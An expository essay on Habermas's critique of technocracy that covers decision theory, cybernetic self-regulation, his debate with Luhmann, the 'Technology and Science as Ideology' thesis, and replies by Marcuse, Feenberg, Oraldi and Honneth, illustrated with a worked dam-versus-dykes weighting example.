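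| Technique | Which means will reach a given goal | They stay outside the calculation and supply the goal |
| Choice | Which of several workable means to prefer | They enter as a fixed ranking of results |
| Strategy | How to act against an opponent who also calculates | They come second to holding out against the opponent |
| Self-regulation | Nothing, because a machine takes over the decisions | The system adjusts them to keep itself stable |

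### Technique and choice

At the level of technique, people use scientific laws to reach a goal they already have. A hydrologist who knows how a river behaves can work out how high a dyke must be to hold back a flood of a given size. Habermas accepted this knowledge but objected to treating it as the only kind, because anyone who does so has to regard "the town deserves protection" as a feeling rather than a claim that people can defend.

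Often several techniques would achieve the same goal, and the laws of nature don't determine which to use. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, provides a way to choose. An analyst lists the options, predicts the results of each, ranks the results by the decision-maker's preferences and applies a rule, such as choosing the option with the highest total. Habermas took his account of the method from the economist Gérard Gäfgen, who defined a value system as a set of rules for scoring consequences. An analyst can use the theory to show that someone's preferences contradict each other, but not that they are bad. For example, it provides no grounds for faulting a government that consistently prefers to ruin a valley.

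Suppose a river floods a town every few years. The government can build a dam upstream, which would submerge several villages, or raise dykes along the banks. An analyst scores both projects from 0 to 10 on safety, cost and preserving villages, with the cheaper project scoring higher on cost. She multiplies each score by a weight for how much that criterion matters, then adds up the results for each project.

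| | Safety | Cost | Villages kept | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 9 | 4 | 1 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Dykes | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

With the first set of weights, the dam's total is 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.2, and it wins easily. With the second set, the dykes win just as easily, although the river, the engineering and the scores are the same.

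The weights set how much a point on one goal counts against a point on another. Under the first set, one point of safety is worth seven points of villages kept, and under the second it is worth one. Measuring the river more carefully might change the dam's safety score from 9 to 8, but it would not show which set of weights is right. That is a practical question in Habermas's sense, and someone has to answer it before the calculation can start. Developers of chatbots face a related problem when they train a "reward model", which turns people's ratings of answers into a single score.

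The analyst might try to get the weights from the residents. Suppose 60% hold the first set and 40% the second. In a vote, the dam wins by 60 to 40. But if the analyst averages everybody's weights, safety gets 0.58, cost 0.2 and villages 0.22, and the dykes win by 6.28 to 6.24. Somebody has to choose between voting and averaging, and the residents' preferences do not determine that choice either.

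Analysts can fairly reply that people who decide without a table also give some things more weight than others, and seldom notice how much. A minister who calls the dam "clearly the better project" can see from the table that this is true only if safety counts far more than the villages. The analyst can also calculate where the answer changes. If cost keeps its weight of 0.2, the dam wins whenever safety has a weight above about 0.58. The two sides can then see exactly what they disagree about, which they might not learn from a long public meeting.

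Habermas has no reason to reject this use of the table, since he also wanted officials to state their values openly. The problem arises when officials use the table in place of argument. A minister who publishes a weight of 0.1 for the villages has disclosed a preference without giving a reason for it. The table also hides some choices, such as the decision to use three criteria and to give the town and the farms downstream a single safety score. Adding up the scores assumes that enough safety can make up for any loss, though a family may think that no amount of safety makes up for losing its parents' graves. The family might change its mind after hearing from people who lost relatives in the last flood, but a fixed weight records only its earlier view.

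### Strategy against an opponent

Game theory, which mathematicians and economists developed in the 1940s, studies choices in which each party tries to anticipate what the others will do. A government dealing with a rival state faces such choices, unlike an engineer dealing with nature, who has no opponent. Habermas was less interested in the theory's solutions than in how such situations affect the values people bring to them.

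Suppose the river rises in a hostile neighbouring country that could release water from its own reservoir during a storm. The government holds the second set of weights, so it cares a good deal about the villages. If the neighbour doesn't release the water, the dykes are worth 7.0 and the dam 4.8. If it does, the dykes break and their total falls to, say, 2.0, while the dam holds and its total stays at 4.8. Under a cautious rule called maximin, a player picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The government therefore builds the dam, which floods the villages it wanted to keep.

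Habermas argued that at this level the task itself introduces a new value, holding out against the opponent. People's original values then count only as far as they are compatible with survival. He connected this with a tradition of political thought, from Thomas Hobbes to the jurist Carl Schmitt, that treats politics as a struggle for self-preservation.

This would be unfair as a criticism of the mathematics. A player in a game may value anything, including the other side's welfare, and in many games both sides gain by agreeing. Players also don't have to expect the worst. Maximin suits pure conflicts, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. If the government thinks a hostile release is possible but unlikely, it can weigh the two results by their probability, and the dykes remain the better choice unless the chance of a release is above 44 per cent.

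Habermas claims, however, that survival becomes the supreme value only when people treat every decision as one against an opponent. Military planners had some reason to think that way during the Cold War, and civilian departments were borrowing their methods at the time. A ministry that views protesting villagers as opponents will try to predict their next move instead of asking them what they want.

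### A society that regulates itself

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Cybernetics extends this idea of feedback to animals, machines and organisations. Habermas's level of self-regulation differs from a thermostat in that nobody chooses the setting.

He reached this level by taking the strategic view to its logical conclusion. If survival is the basic value, planners no longer need to ask what a society wants, only how to organise its decisions so that it survives whatever happens. They can replace particular goals with formal ones such as stability and adaptability. A learning machine could in principle take over this work and revise its own program as circumstances change. The values that decision theory had treated as fixed would then become adjustable too.

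In the river valley, such a machine might run the dams, the compensation payments and the public information together. It would register the loss of a village as a disturbance, such as protests, lawsuits or delays. It could respond by sparing the village, paying more or changing how the authorities present the project, whichever restores calm at the lowest cost. It would give a high weight to a village that protests loudly and almost none to one whose elderly residents leave quietly, although nobody would have judged that the quiet village mattered less.

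Habermas quoted the reasoning behind this picture from a manuscript by Rittel, the design theorist from Ulm. Rittel observed that values do not stay fixed for long. What people can want depends on what is possible, and their wants in turn affect what they make possible. He concluded that planners should stop looking for a single strategy for the coming decades and instead ask what kind of organisation can cope with surprises.

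Dewey had made much the same observation about goals and means, and Habermas built his pragmatistic model on it. The disagreement is about how values should change. In a discussion, people give up a value because they have heard a better reason or understood what they would lose by keeping it, whereas in a self-regulating system a value changes because the change restores the balance. The villagers may end up wanting less in either case, but they could explain why only if they had discussed it.

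In 1963, Habermas admitted that this last level was still largely fiction. He called it a negative utopia and saw an irony in it. Positivists had separated reason from decision to protect science from dogma. But if values are mere decisions, it is not irrational to let a machine change them, and the attempt to free people from unexamined authority leaves them under one that cannot explain its decisions.

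People can use decision theory without progressing through all four levels. A town can compare a dam with dykes without thinking of its neighbours as opponents or building a machine to govern itself. Habermas shows what follows if people accept no rational standard except success.

Defenders of self-regulation also have difficulty saying what stability means for a society. An animal has a skin and a body temperature, and a biologist can tell when it is dead. In *Legitimation Crisis*, first published in German in 1973, Habermas (1976) points out that societies have no such clear boundaries and no agreed point at which they cease to exist. A country that replaces its monarchy with a republic has either survived a crisis or come to an end, depending on what one thinks essential to it. The values that must stay within limits are given in a biological system, but Habermas argues that people in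 a society can only find them through public discussion informed by the facts. The instruction "keep society stable" therefore raises the practical question of which features of the society are worth keeping.

### Man-machine systems and Kahn's forecasts

Five years after the essay on decision, Habermas returned to cybernetics near the end of "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". Voskuhl traces the essay's cybernetic vocabulary partly to systems theory, which was by then one of the most influential frameworks in West German sociology.

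Habermas distinguished between planners using the vocabulary of these fields to understand a firm or a society as a self-regulating system and using it to reorganise the firm or society as one. The reorganised version would be a "man-machine system" in which human behaviour is a component like any other. He accepted that the difference mattered, but thought systems analysis tended to lead from the description to the reorganisation.

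He used Gehlen's account of technology as a series of replacements to explain what would be new about this. Tools first took over the work of hands and legs, engines replaced muscle power, instruments extended the senses, and computers were beginning to take over some of the brain's work. Each step moved purposive-rational action from the human body into a machine. In the last step, planners would fit people themselves into the apparatus, turning *homo faber*, the human being as maker, into *homo fabricatus*, something made.

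Habermas looked for signs of this in the forecasts of Herman Kahn, an American strategist who had worked on nuclear war at RAND and then founded the Hudson Institute to study the future. In 1967 Kahn published a list of innovations he considered likely by the end of the century. Habermas picked out those among the first fifty that concerned controlling behaviour. They included new methods of surveillance, more reliable propaganda and "educational" techniques, electronic stimulation of the brain, drugs to alter mood and personality, and genetic influence on a person's constitution.

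Kahn's techniques worried Habermas because they would bypass the beliefs through which norms normally guide behaviour. Someone who leaves an unlocked bicycle alone because stealing is wrong can also ask whether the law on theft treats poor people fairly. If a drug removes the wish to take the bicycle, the person behaves the same way but no longer has a rule in mind to question. Societies have always trained their members, often harshly, but through beliefs that people could later examine. Adapting a phrase of Marx's, Habermas said that under Kahn's techniques people would make their history with will but without consciousness.

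Kahn's forecasts are poor evidence that any of this was coming, because he listed what seemed technically likely without showing that any government would use it to replace law and morality. Habermas called such predictions highly controversial, and said he was not claiming that the "cybernetic dream" was coming true, or even that it could. He thought the dream took vague assumptions of technocratic thinking to their conclusion, which made them easier to recognise. Even if he was right about that, Kahn's list may be too loosely chosen to show a trend.

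### Luhmann's case against steering by discussion

Niklas Luhmann was a much harder opponent than Kahn. He had been a civil servant in Lower Saxony before he became a sociologist, and he developed systems theory into an account of society as a whole. In 1971 he and Habermas published a joint volume, *Theorie der Gesellschaft oder Sozialtechnologie* ("Theory of Society or Social Technology"), in which Habermas called Luhmann's theory the most advanced form of technocratic consciousness, the belief that practical questions are really technical ones. Habermas returned to the dispute in the chapter "Complexity and Democracy" of *Legitimation Crisis*.

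Luhmann starts from the complexity of the world, which always offers more possibilities than anyone can consider. Every person and organisation therefore has to select, and each selection could have turned out differently. Modern societies have made this problem worse by becoming freer. A modern state can change the taxes, schools and inheritance rules that a medieval village could do little about, and each change affects the others. The result is bewildering for an individual, as Luhmann put it in a line Habermas quotes: "Almost everything could be possible, and I can change almost nothing."

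On this view, shared norms no longer hold a complex society together. The economy, the law and the sciences each work by their own criteria, and the state has no common morality to guide its decisions. The political system has to produce support for its own decisions. Luhmann thought officials can plan well only if other parts of the political system win that support, so that the planners need not wait for it.

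Luhmann added an argument against participation that does not depend on citizens being ignorant or selfish. Deciding means eliminating alternatives. If a council considers fifty routes for a bypass instead of two, it rejects forty-nine instead of one. A more thorough process therefore rejects more proposals, and more people have worked for nothing. Luhmann concluded that demanding everyone's intensive participation would "make a principle of frustration". Participation also takes time. If 10,000 residents each speak for five minutes about a new flood plan, the hearing lasts 833 hours, or more than a hundred working days.

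To locate this position, Habermas sorted planning by whether officials plan step by step or for the whole society at once, and by whether the people affected have an equal chance to take part in the discussion.

| | Step-by-step planning | Comprehensive planning |
|---|---|---|
| **Without those affected** | Officials react to problems singly and keep controversial goals off the table | Officials plan for the whole society, shielded from parties and the public |
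| **With those affected** | Citizens discuss goals as each problem arises | Citizens discuss the goals of the plan as a whole |

Luhmann held that complex societies are left with comprehensive planning by a shielded administration, though he did not present this as a recommendation. He blamed failed plans on officials' dependence on parties, interest groups and the public, which kept them from examining their own work. He expected that an administration able to plan comprehensively would merge with science and investigate itself. He accepted the risk that it would then solve problems that were not the society's. In the river valley, the planning office might perfect its flood forecasts for years while the residents worried about losing their school.

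### Habermas's answer and its limits

Habermas first disputed that the evidence favoured Luhmann's diagnosis. Other West German researchers had studied the same failures and explained them differently. The political scientist Frieder Naschold thought administrations planned badly because they were too isolated, and that citizens who took part could warn officials early and tell them which values were at stake. Claus Offe, who had also argued against Schelsky, blamed the economy, which makes contradictory demands on the state and which the state cannot control while investment stays in private hands.

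Fritz Scharpf, another political scientist, found a limit inside the administration. Offices that deal with interdependent problems have to coordinate, and this work grows faster than the number of offices. Ten offices form 45 pairs that may need to agree, while twenty form 190. Scharpf expected an attempt to coordinate everything at once to end in paralysis, even if no powerful interest opposed it. This is a strong point against Luhmann, who assumed that a sufficiently independent administration could increase its capacity without limit.

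Habermas conceded that genuine participation probably reduces an administration's capacity to plan. If citizens controlled the economy, some complexity would disappear, because officials would no longer have to repair the damage that unplanned growth causes. But open discussion adds complexity of its own, and he thought it likely to add more than citizen control would remove. He saw one case in which participation might still do no worse. If comprehensive planning reaches Scharpf's limit early, an administration shielded from public discussion will get stuck as well.

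This concession makes his position clearer than it was in the 1960s essays, where the pragmatistic model seemed to promise both greater legitimacy and better solutions, as in the case of the low dam. He now accepts that democracy may be less efficient, but asks why efficiency should decide the matter. Luhmann measured a society's development by its capacity to steer itself. Habermas replied that a society might also advance in its moral ideas and accept weaker steering as a result. The abolition of slavery would be an example, though not one he used. Few people would call it a step backwards even if it had made a country harder to administer.

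Habermas and Luhmann disagreed more deeply about what counts as rational. Habermas distinguished three standards for a planning theory. The standard in decision theory is whether someone has chosen suitable means, and in systems theory it is whether a system maintains itself. The third, which he called practical rationality, is whether the people subject to a norm could accept it for good reasons. Luhmann's theory has no place for this third standard. He assumed from the outset that modern people get their motives from whatever the system requires and no longer from norms they find convincing. Habermas regarded that as an empirical claim that needed testing. His own theory might turn out to be wrong if people had stopped caring about justification, whereas Luhmann's method treated that change as already complete.

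The book contains no such test. Habermas wrote that he did not see how observation could directly settle whether societies still depend on reasons, and he turned to asking whether people should want them to. He argued that anyone who asks this in earnest has already answered it, because asking it means asking for reasons. He called this commitment a partiality for reason, returning to an idea from the end of the 1963 essay.

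The argument works against someone who joins the discussion, but Habermas admitted that it has less force against Luhmann. If one side measures everything by whether the system keeps working, the interest in reason is just one interest among others. Habermas still ended the book by saying he would fight for "old European human dignity", borrowing Luhmann's mocking label for outdated ideas.

Luhmann's practical challenge also remains. Ten thousand residents cannot all speak, so somebody has to decide who speaks for them, which questions reach them and when the discussion stops. *Legitimation Crisis* defends the right to take part without describing institutions that could handle so many people. A shielded administration, however, still has to find out what people need. Luhmann's remark about solving the wrong problems shows that he knew this, but he had no worked-out answer either.

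Habermas later moved some way towards Luhmann in *The Theory of Communicative Action*, which Greven placed in the tradition of the technical state. He accepted that money and power steer the economy and the administration, but tried to keep them out of the rest of social life. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, the last section of the final chapter, he calls their intrusion "internal colonization" and takes the spread of legal regulation in West Germany as his example. The philosopher Axel Honneth objects in *The Critique of Power* that this division rests on two fictions, that organisations have no norms and that everyday communication is free of power. Clerks in a tax office also argue about what is fair, and one person can dominate a family discussion. If Honneth is right, Habermas conceded more to Luhmann than he needed to, because even the most technical planning office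 already contains people who can ask each other for reasons.

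## Why did he call technology and science an ideology?

Luhmann assumed that people in modern societies no longer need to find a government's decisions convincing. Habermas thought they still did, so he had to explain why citizens put up with decisions that nobody had justified to them. In "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", he argued that they did so because they had come to see these decisions as technical, and few people expect a say in technical matters.

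He dedicated the 1968 book containing the essay to Herbert Marcuse, who, as Open Library notes, turned seventy that July. The dedication marked the birthday, but the essay adopts one of Marcuse's ideas and rejects another. *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies* (Habermas, 1968) is a shorter version of the argument, which he gave as a lecture that year at a summer school on the Yugoslav island of Korčula. He later allowed an English translation on condition that readers treat the lecture as a rough summary and as a reply to Freyer, Schelsky and Gehlen.

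### From fair exchange to managed growth

An ideology, in the sense Habermas took from Karl Marx, is a set of beliefs that makes a form of power look fair or natural, so that the people under it do not question it. Kings had justified their power by religion and custom, but nineteenth-century capitalism seemed to need no such justification. A mill worker and a mill owner signed a contract as free persons, and each supposedly gave as much as he received. Marx argued that the exchange was unequal, because the owner kept part of what the worker produced. But as long as people believed the exchange was fair, the owner did not seem to have power over the worker.

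Marx expected workers to notice that their treatment broke the promise of fair exchange, and to organise against the owners. He also expected the economy to run into crises that private owners could not prevent. Habermas argued that neither condition for a revolution still held, because governments now managed the economy and science had become a leading source of growth. Both changes had begun in the last quarter of the nineteenth century.

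West Germany's Stability and Growth Act of 1967 made economic management a legal duty, requiring the federal and state governments to aim for stable prices, high employment, balanced foreign trade and steady growth. Once a government accepts such duties, people stop seeing unemployment as beyond its control, and they can ask why it helped the steelworks but not the shipyard. The government cannot answer that the market is fair, because it has just corrected the market, and it cannot go back to claiming that God or custom put it in charge.

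On Habermas's account, governments offered a substitute by promising secure jobs, stable incomes and a chance to get ahead. In return, citizens stayed loyal to an economy that remained privately owned. People still believed that they earned their position by achievement, but schools now did much of the sorting once left to the market.

This promise changed the content of politics. Earlier rulers had to appeal to some idea of the good life, even if they served it badly. A government that has promised stability spends its time preventing recessions, shortages and strikes. Habermas called such politics negative because its purpose is "just to keep the system going". Officials face one technical question after another, and the practical question of what the economy is for hardly comes up.

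Habermas had already argued that such a government benefits from a passive public, and the lecture adds an economic reason. Citizens who discuss how to raise investment may go on to ask why private investors should decide what gets built. He thought the mass media helped keep people out of these discussions.

Habermas still had to explain why people would find their own exclusion reasonable, so he borrowed Marcuse's idea that technology and science can serve as an ideology. From the late nineteenth century, large firms ran their own research laboratories. States also commissioned research, mainly for the military, and its results later reached civilian products. Habermas concluded that if research does so much to raise output, economists can no longer trace value back to hours of simple labour, as Marx had done.

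When growth depends on research, technical progress starts to look like an independent force. A minister may say that the country must train more physicists or fall behind. The claim persuades people because it is partly true, since the competition is real and growth does depend on research. But interests still steer research, as Habermas had argued against Schelsky. He now added that these interests had become so closely tied to keeping the system running that people no longer recognised them and saw only tasks that progress required governments to carry out.

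Schelsky had described the same appearance and taken it for reality. Honneth observes that Habermas accepted much of the technocratic conservatives' description of modern societies but disputed their interpretation of it.

The argument is weakest where Habermas concludes that citizens were leaving practical questions alone. He gives good reasons to think that a managed economy runs more smoothly when they do, but this does not show that they did. The empirical studies he cited in the lecture were about student activists, not ordinary voters. In 1972, 91 per cent of West German voters took part in an election fought largely over Willy Brandt's treaties with the Eastern bloc, which raised the practical question of how to live with former enemies. Habermas's account fits economic policy much better, because governments did present growth as a goal that no sensible person could dispute.

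### An ideology without a promise

The belief in fair exchange deceived workers, but they could also use it against their employers. British trade unionists demanded "a fair day's wage for a fair day's work", and an employer who believed in fair exchange could not easily reject the principle. Technocratic consciousness contains no idea of justice that critics could use this way. If officials say a wage freeze is necessary for stability, a worker can dispute the forecast, but calling the freeze unfair seems beside the point.

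| | Belief in fair exchange | Technocratic consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects from question | Owners' power over workers | The exclusion of citizens from practical questions |
| What it offers | A promise of justice | Money and leisure |
| What critics can appeal to | The broken promise | Nothing within the belief itself |
| Whose interest it harms | Mainly the workers' | Everyone's interest in deciding how to live |

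Habermas called technocratic consciousness "less ideological" than its predecessors in one respect, because the satisfactions it offers, such as wages and holidays, are real rather than imaginary. But he also considered it harder to resist, and described it as a "glassy background ideology". People can rely on the assumption that politics is technical without stating it, just as they look through glass without noticing it.

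Habermas thought the arrangement satisfied people's interest in more goods and shorter working hours but suppressed their interest in taking part in the decisions on which their lives depended. The labour movement had always fought for both. He reasoned that a government would have little to fear from organised workers if it could grant them the goods and shorter hours without a part in those decisions.

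Habermas thought that class differences remained but that open conflict had moved to groups outside the central bargain between employers and workers. He followed Claus Offe, who argued that governments respond first to conflicts that threaten the economy and neglect the rest. Habermas's example was the uprisings in Black neighbourhoods of American cities. Workers can strike, but people the economy hardly employs have no labour to withdraw. They can appeal to the conscience of others or, in desperation, riot. They might provoke the state into harsh repression, but Habermas did not think they could change the system unless more privileged groups joined them.

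This part of the diagnosis soon looked dated. In September 1969 tens of thousands of West German steelworkers and miners walked out without their unions' approval. They wanted more pay, so Habermas could say they were asking for a larger share of the compensation. But they were also angry that company profits had risen much faster than wages, so the old idea of a fair exchange still had some force.

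Habermas thought the system was vulnerable because a government that appeals only to results has no other claim on people's loyalty when the results fail to satisfy them. He expected the challenge to come from students. The American studies he had read described activists from comfortable homes, often with good marks and liberal parents, who were less interested in careers than other students. Higher incomes would not win them over, because they objected to being paid for their agreement. In his view, people who had grown up with plenty could no longer see why competition and discipline should rule their lives.

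Later events only partly supported his argument. The environmental and anti-nuclear movements of the 1970s raised practical questions about growth, and many of their members were young and well educated. But when growth faltered and West German unemployment passed one million in 1975, voters did not withdraw their loyalty from the state, and they narrowly re-elected the government the following year. People may have had other reasons for supporting the state, such as attachment to the constitution or fear of the alternatives, and Habermas's 1968 account of legitimacy left little room for these.

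He applied the criticism to the socialist countries too. He thought socialism had no way to show that it was better as long as both sides in the Cold War competed over growth, consumer goods and working hours. He wanted people to judge an economic system by how far it let them make decisions democratically, and by that measure the bureaucratic socialism of the Soviet bloc failed as well.

### Two kinds of rationalization

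Habermas argued that Weber's word "rationalization" covered two kinds of improvement. The first is better techniques, which give people more control over nature and over organised work. The second is improvement in the norms people live by, which Habermas thought could come about only by "removing restrictions on communication". He argued that governments were pursuing only the first, but he did not want less rationality in public life.

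A hospital might buy a scheduling system that cuts the wait for a hip operation from ten months to six. Its technique has improved, but its junior nurses may still be afraid to contradict a surgeon, and nobody may be able to explain why visitors have to leave at six o'clock. In a passage Honneth quotes, Habermas proposed three signs that norms are becoming more rational. They become less repressive, so the nurses can speak without fear. They become less rigid, so a nurse can sometimes take part in decisions that only surgeons used to make. And people can step back from a rule and apply it flexibly, so a ward sister could let a dying patient's husband stay past six and explain why the reason for the rule does not apply to him.

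The hospital could make either improvement without the other. A faster schedule might make it harder to object, if the software allots eight minutes to each patient and leaves no time for discussion. Marxists had often assumed that growing productive power would eventually set people free. Habermas replied that it gives them the means for a freer life, but they still have to work out how to arrange one.

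He also used the distinction to explain why technocracy was tempting. Human beings have always shaped nature deliberately, but they have mostly let their institutions change without planning. When new factory machinery changed working hours, for example, households adjusted their mealtimes afterwards, though nobody had voted on the change. Technocratic planners notice this passivity and propose to control society as deliberately as engineers control a river.

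Habermas agreed that people should do more than adjust to technological change, but he objected to managing social norms the way engineers manage a river. Unlike a river, people have views about how they ought to live. If planners apply engineering methods to norms, some people control others, and the society as a whole is no more self-governing than before. People can take charge of their norms together only by discussing them.

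### Marcuse and a different science

Habermas (1968) wrote his essay for the birthday of Herbert Marcuse, a German émigré teaching in California whom many student radicals read. It opens with Marcuse's view that what Weber called rationality was really a particular form of political domination, which nobody acknowledged because it appeared in the name of reason.

Marcuse held not only that governments use science to excuse themselves, but that domination was part of technology itself. *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory* (Oraldi, 2023) quotes him describing technology as a historical project that reflects "what a society and its ruling interests intend to do with men and things". In his view, scientists learn to see nature as material to be controlled, and a society that thinks this way comes to see people as material too. Changing who owns the existing machines would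 therefore not be enough to create a free society, which would need a different science and technology.

Habermas replied that technology, if it is a project at all, is a "project of the human species as a whole". As long as people must work on their surroundings to survive, they need to know what works. Gehlen's account of tools as replacements for human organs supported this view, because it tied technology to the human body rather than to any one economic system.

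Habermas also questioned Marcuse's alternative, in which people would treat nature as a partner instead of exploiting it. He had some sympathy with this wish, which he traced to Jewish and Protestant mysticism, but pointed out that treating something as a partner means talking to it and letting it answer, which nature does not do. People might come to regard animals and landscapes less coldly once they could speak freely with one another, but this would change interaction without producing a different physics.

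Agger (1976), in *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science*, sided with Marcuse. He noted that Marcuse mostly criticised the uses of technology in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), and found domination in technical reason as such only in later work. Agger thought Habermas had stopped at the earlier position and was therefore the less radical of the two.

Agger's more interesting complaint is about experts. He thought the deepest source of alienation was the division of labour between people who think and people who carry out the work. He believed Marcuse's new science would end this division by treating everybody as capable of serious inquiry. He thought Habermas had an "emotional affinity" for the technocrat, though a reforming one. The complaint is partly fair, because in Habermas's essays citizens question scientists and tell them what they need but do no science themselves. Villagers who measure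 the pollution in their own river, for example, have a kind of power they would lack if they had to wait for the ministry's report.

But the villagers can take their samples with ordinary scientific methods. Their project requires distributing skills and equipment differently, which Habermas could support without changing what counts as a measurement. Agger concedes that Marcuse's remarks on the new science were tentative. Its defenders have not given an example of a finding that would count as valid in the new science but not in the old, so they have not shown that it would be a different science rather than the same one under better control.

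Part of Marcuse's objection survives, because interests can influence what engineers and farmers understand by efficiency, long before anyone decides how to use the result. For example, one farmer might spray against beetles, while another rotates crops so that the beetles never build up. By Habermas's standard both use techniques, since both go by what works. But the second farmer's idea of what works includes the health of the soil and the insects. Agricultural colleges taught spraying for decades, partly because chemical firms had products to sell, and students learned it as simply the efficient method.

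### Is technology neutral?

The philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg, who had studied under Marcuse, made a more careful objection. If technology expresses only a general human interest in controlling nature, he argued, it carries no particular group's values, and critics have nothing to look for in a design. Habermas did think technology does damage when officials extend technical thinking to practical questions. But Feenberg replied that this still treats technology as neutral within its proper place, and that even there people never act from pure efficiency, because they always choose means in light of social values.

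City buses are a simple example, though not Feenberg's. Engineers in the 1960s could compare designs by cost per passenger and pick the cheapest, which had steep steps that kept people in wheelchairs from boarding. This exclusion did not count against the design, because engineers counted only people who boarded as passengers. It could happen without any engineer disliking disabled people. After campaigners won low-floor buses, engineers again looked for the cheapest design, but they now included wheelchair users among the passengers.

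Oraldi accepts that Habermas often sounds as if technology were neutral, but thinks this can be fixed by separating technique from technology, which Habermas conflated. Technique is a procedure for reaching a goal, and it answers only "how to" questions. Technology consists of artificial objects and the ways people relate to the world through them. Oraldi's example of a technique is knowing how to cook well, while washing machines, windmills and the internet are technologies. A technique may be neutral even though somebody's interests helped shape every actual object.

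Oraldi finds support for this in Habermas's writings. In a 1954 essay, Habermas rejected the popular idea that technology is a neutral tool whose effects depend entirely on its users' morals. In 1968 he wrote that "social interests still determine the direction, functions, and pace of technical progress". Oraldi concludes that a general human interest in technology can exist alongside particular interests in particular machines. Every society needs shelter, for example, but a castle and a row of cottages are not politically equivalent.

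He then borrows from Langdon Winner, an American political theorist who argued that some technologies favour certain political arrangements. The link is strong for the atomic bomb, which Winner thought nobody could manage safely without a strict chain of command. It is weaker for solar panels, which suit local control because people can install them house by house, though a dictatorship can use them too. Oraldi goes further and says weapons are political in every age, because their users have to divide the world into friends and enemies. This is too sweeping, since deer hunters make no such division. Winner's weaker claim is enough to show that designs can be political, and Habermas's account of human needs doesn't rule it out.

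Oraldi also argues that Habermas was wrong to place technology wholly on the side of work. Unlike a hammer, which people use on things, a telephone lets people reach each other. Two friends who make up after a quarrel over the phone are engaged in interaction, even though the telephone line is a technical system. The same holds for writing, film and video games. This objection is harder to answer than the one about neutrality because it concerns the basic classification rather than just an omission.

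Oraldi's repair still faces a difficulty, because even a pure procedure needs a standard of success, and what counts as cooking "well" depends on who is eating. The bus engineers' method of comparing costs looked neutral only because someone had already decided whom to count. A technique is neutral once people have fixed the goal and agreed on which side effects matter, but they rarely do both before they start designing.

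Habermas can accept this if he uses his distinction to sort questions instead of objects. How to carry sixty people at the lowest cost is a technical question. Who should be able to ride is a practical question, and both come up in the same drawing office. Feenberg's criticism then gives Habermas more to criticise, since an engineer who decides who can ride while seeming to answer only the technical question is doing what technocratic officials do, on a smaller scale. But Habermas must then give up speaking of technology as a whole as if it belonged to work.

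### Power inside both spheres

Honneth traces the two fictions he found in Habermas's 1981 theory, organisations without norms and everyday life without power, to the 1968 essay. There Habermas sorted institutions by the kind of action that predominates in them, assigning the economy and the state apparatus to purposive-rational action and the family to interaction. Honneth argues that this wrongly turns an analytical distinction into a factual one. Any real activity has both aspects, but Habermas began to treat them as separate areas of society.

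Efficiency seldom determines how people organise a workplace. A factory can build cars on a moving line, where each worker repeats one motion all day, or let teams assemble whole sections, as Volvo did at a plant it opened in Kalmar, Sweden, in 1974. The choice depends partly on how much control managers want and how much monotony workers will accept. Honneth adds that workers can stop accepting these conditions at any moment, as the West German strikers did in 1969. Nobody could feel cheated in an economy without norms, though it could still have competitors and breakdowns.

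The other half of the division is also open to objection. Habermas described capitalism as imposing calculation on a way of life that had rested on shared norms. Honneth replies that poor people before capitalism also had to organise much of their daily life around survival. A peasant family deciding in February how much of its seed corn it could safely eat was calculating, as a merchant would. If the father alone decided, he was also exercising power over the rest of the family.

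Honneth thinks some of Habermas's own writings contain a better theory, in which groups struggle over norms, including those of work and government, and the winners shape institutions. On that view, technocracy is one side's success in a conflict that can start again. In the version Habermas preferred, technocracy is the expansion of one sphere into another. The theory Honneth prefers explains strikes and protests more easily, but it is less helpful for deciding when an expert's authority is legitimate.

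### System and lifeworld

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas revised this division. The "lifeworld" is the stock of background convictions that people share, rarely state, and rely on to understand one another. The "system" consists of areas in which money and power coordinate what people do. A woman buying bread has to agree with the baker only on the price. Habermas regarded this as a relief, because a large society could not function if people had to talk through every purchase and tax bill.

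He also gave a more complex account of how the two had separated. As people stopped taking tradition on trust, they had to reach more agreements by discussion, which made them freer but took effort and often failed. Money and power could then take over much of the coordination and spread into the rest of social life, a process he called "internal colonization" and warned against. Kavoulakos, in *Constitutional state and democracy*, explains that this does damage because only communication can renew moral conscience and solidarity.

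In 1968 Habermas worried that people believed something false about politics. By 1981 he thought modern societies could do without such a belief, because everyday consciousness had become too fragmented to form any overall picture. Specialists in law, science and art developed their knowledge among themselves, and little of it reached other people. If a citizen cannot connect what an economist tells her with what a doctor tells her, no ideology is needed to keep her from questioning society as a whole.

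This is a more plausible account of passivity than the one from 1968, since it does not require millions of people to share an unspoken doctrine. But Honneth points out that by treating production and administration as norm-free, Habermas lost the means to criticise how people organise them. He could object when a ministry ran schools like a business, but he had little to say about how the business itself was run. His theory no longer included the older Marxist demand that workers manage their own factories.

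Feenberg proposed a different correction, adding technology to money and power as a third medium that coordinates people without discussion. For example, a speed bump slows drivers without persuading them, and unlike a speed limit, it gives them no rule to dispute. Habermas's 1981 account describes how prices and orders replace discussion, but it doesn't give built objects a similar role.

### Law, experts and Europe

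In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, Habermas took back part of his 1981 position. The administration still operates through power, but that power is legitimate only if it follows from laws that citizens could help to shape. Associations, protest groups and the press notice problems and argue about them. Parliament turns some of the resulting opinion into statutes, which officials must carry out. Elections, statutes and courts determine how discussion takes effect. The pragmatistic model of the 1960s had lacked such institutions, and they partly answer Lübbe's complaint that talk has to end somewhere.

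Habermas saw experts as both necessary and dangerous. He took from the American political scientist Robert Dahl the warning that officials who monopolise specialist knowledge can act as guardians over citizens who are unable to check them. But he thought the monopoly was less secure than it looked, because scientists who advise on a contested matter such as nuclear power reveal their value judgements and begin to disagree in public. Citizens' groups can then find experts of their own. He pointed out that nuclear energy, genetic engineering and environmental destruction had become political issues because outsiders raised them.

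He also recognised that officials often have to weigh goals when they apply a loosely worded law. In such cases he wanted the people affected to take part before the decision, not just have a right of appeal afterwards. This brings practical questions back into the administration, where Honneth had said they belonged.

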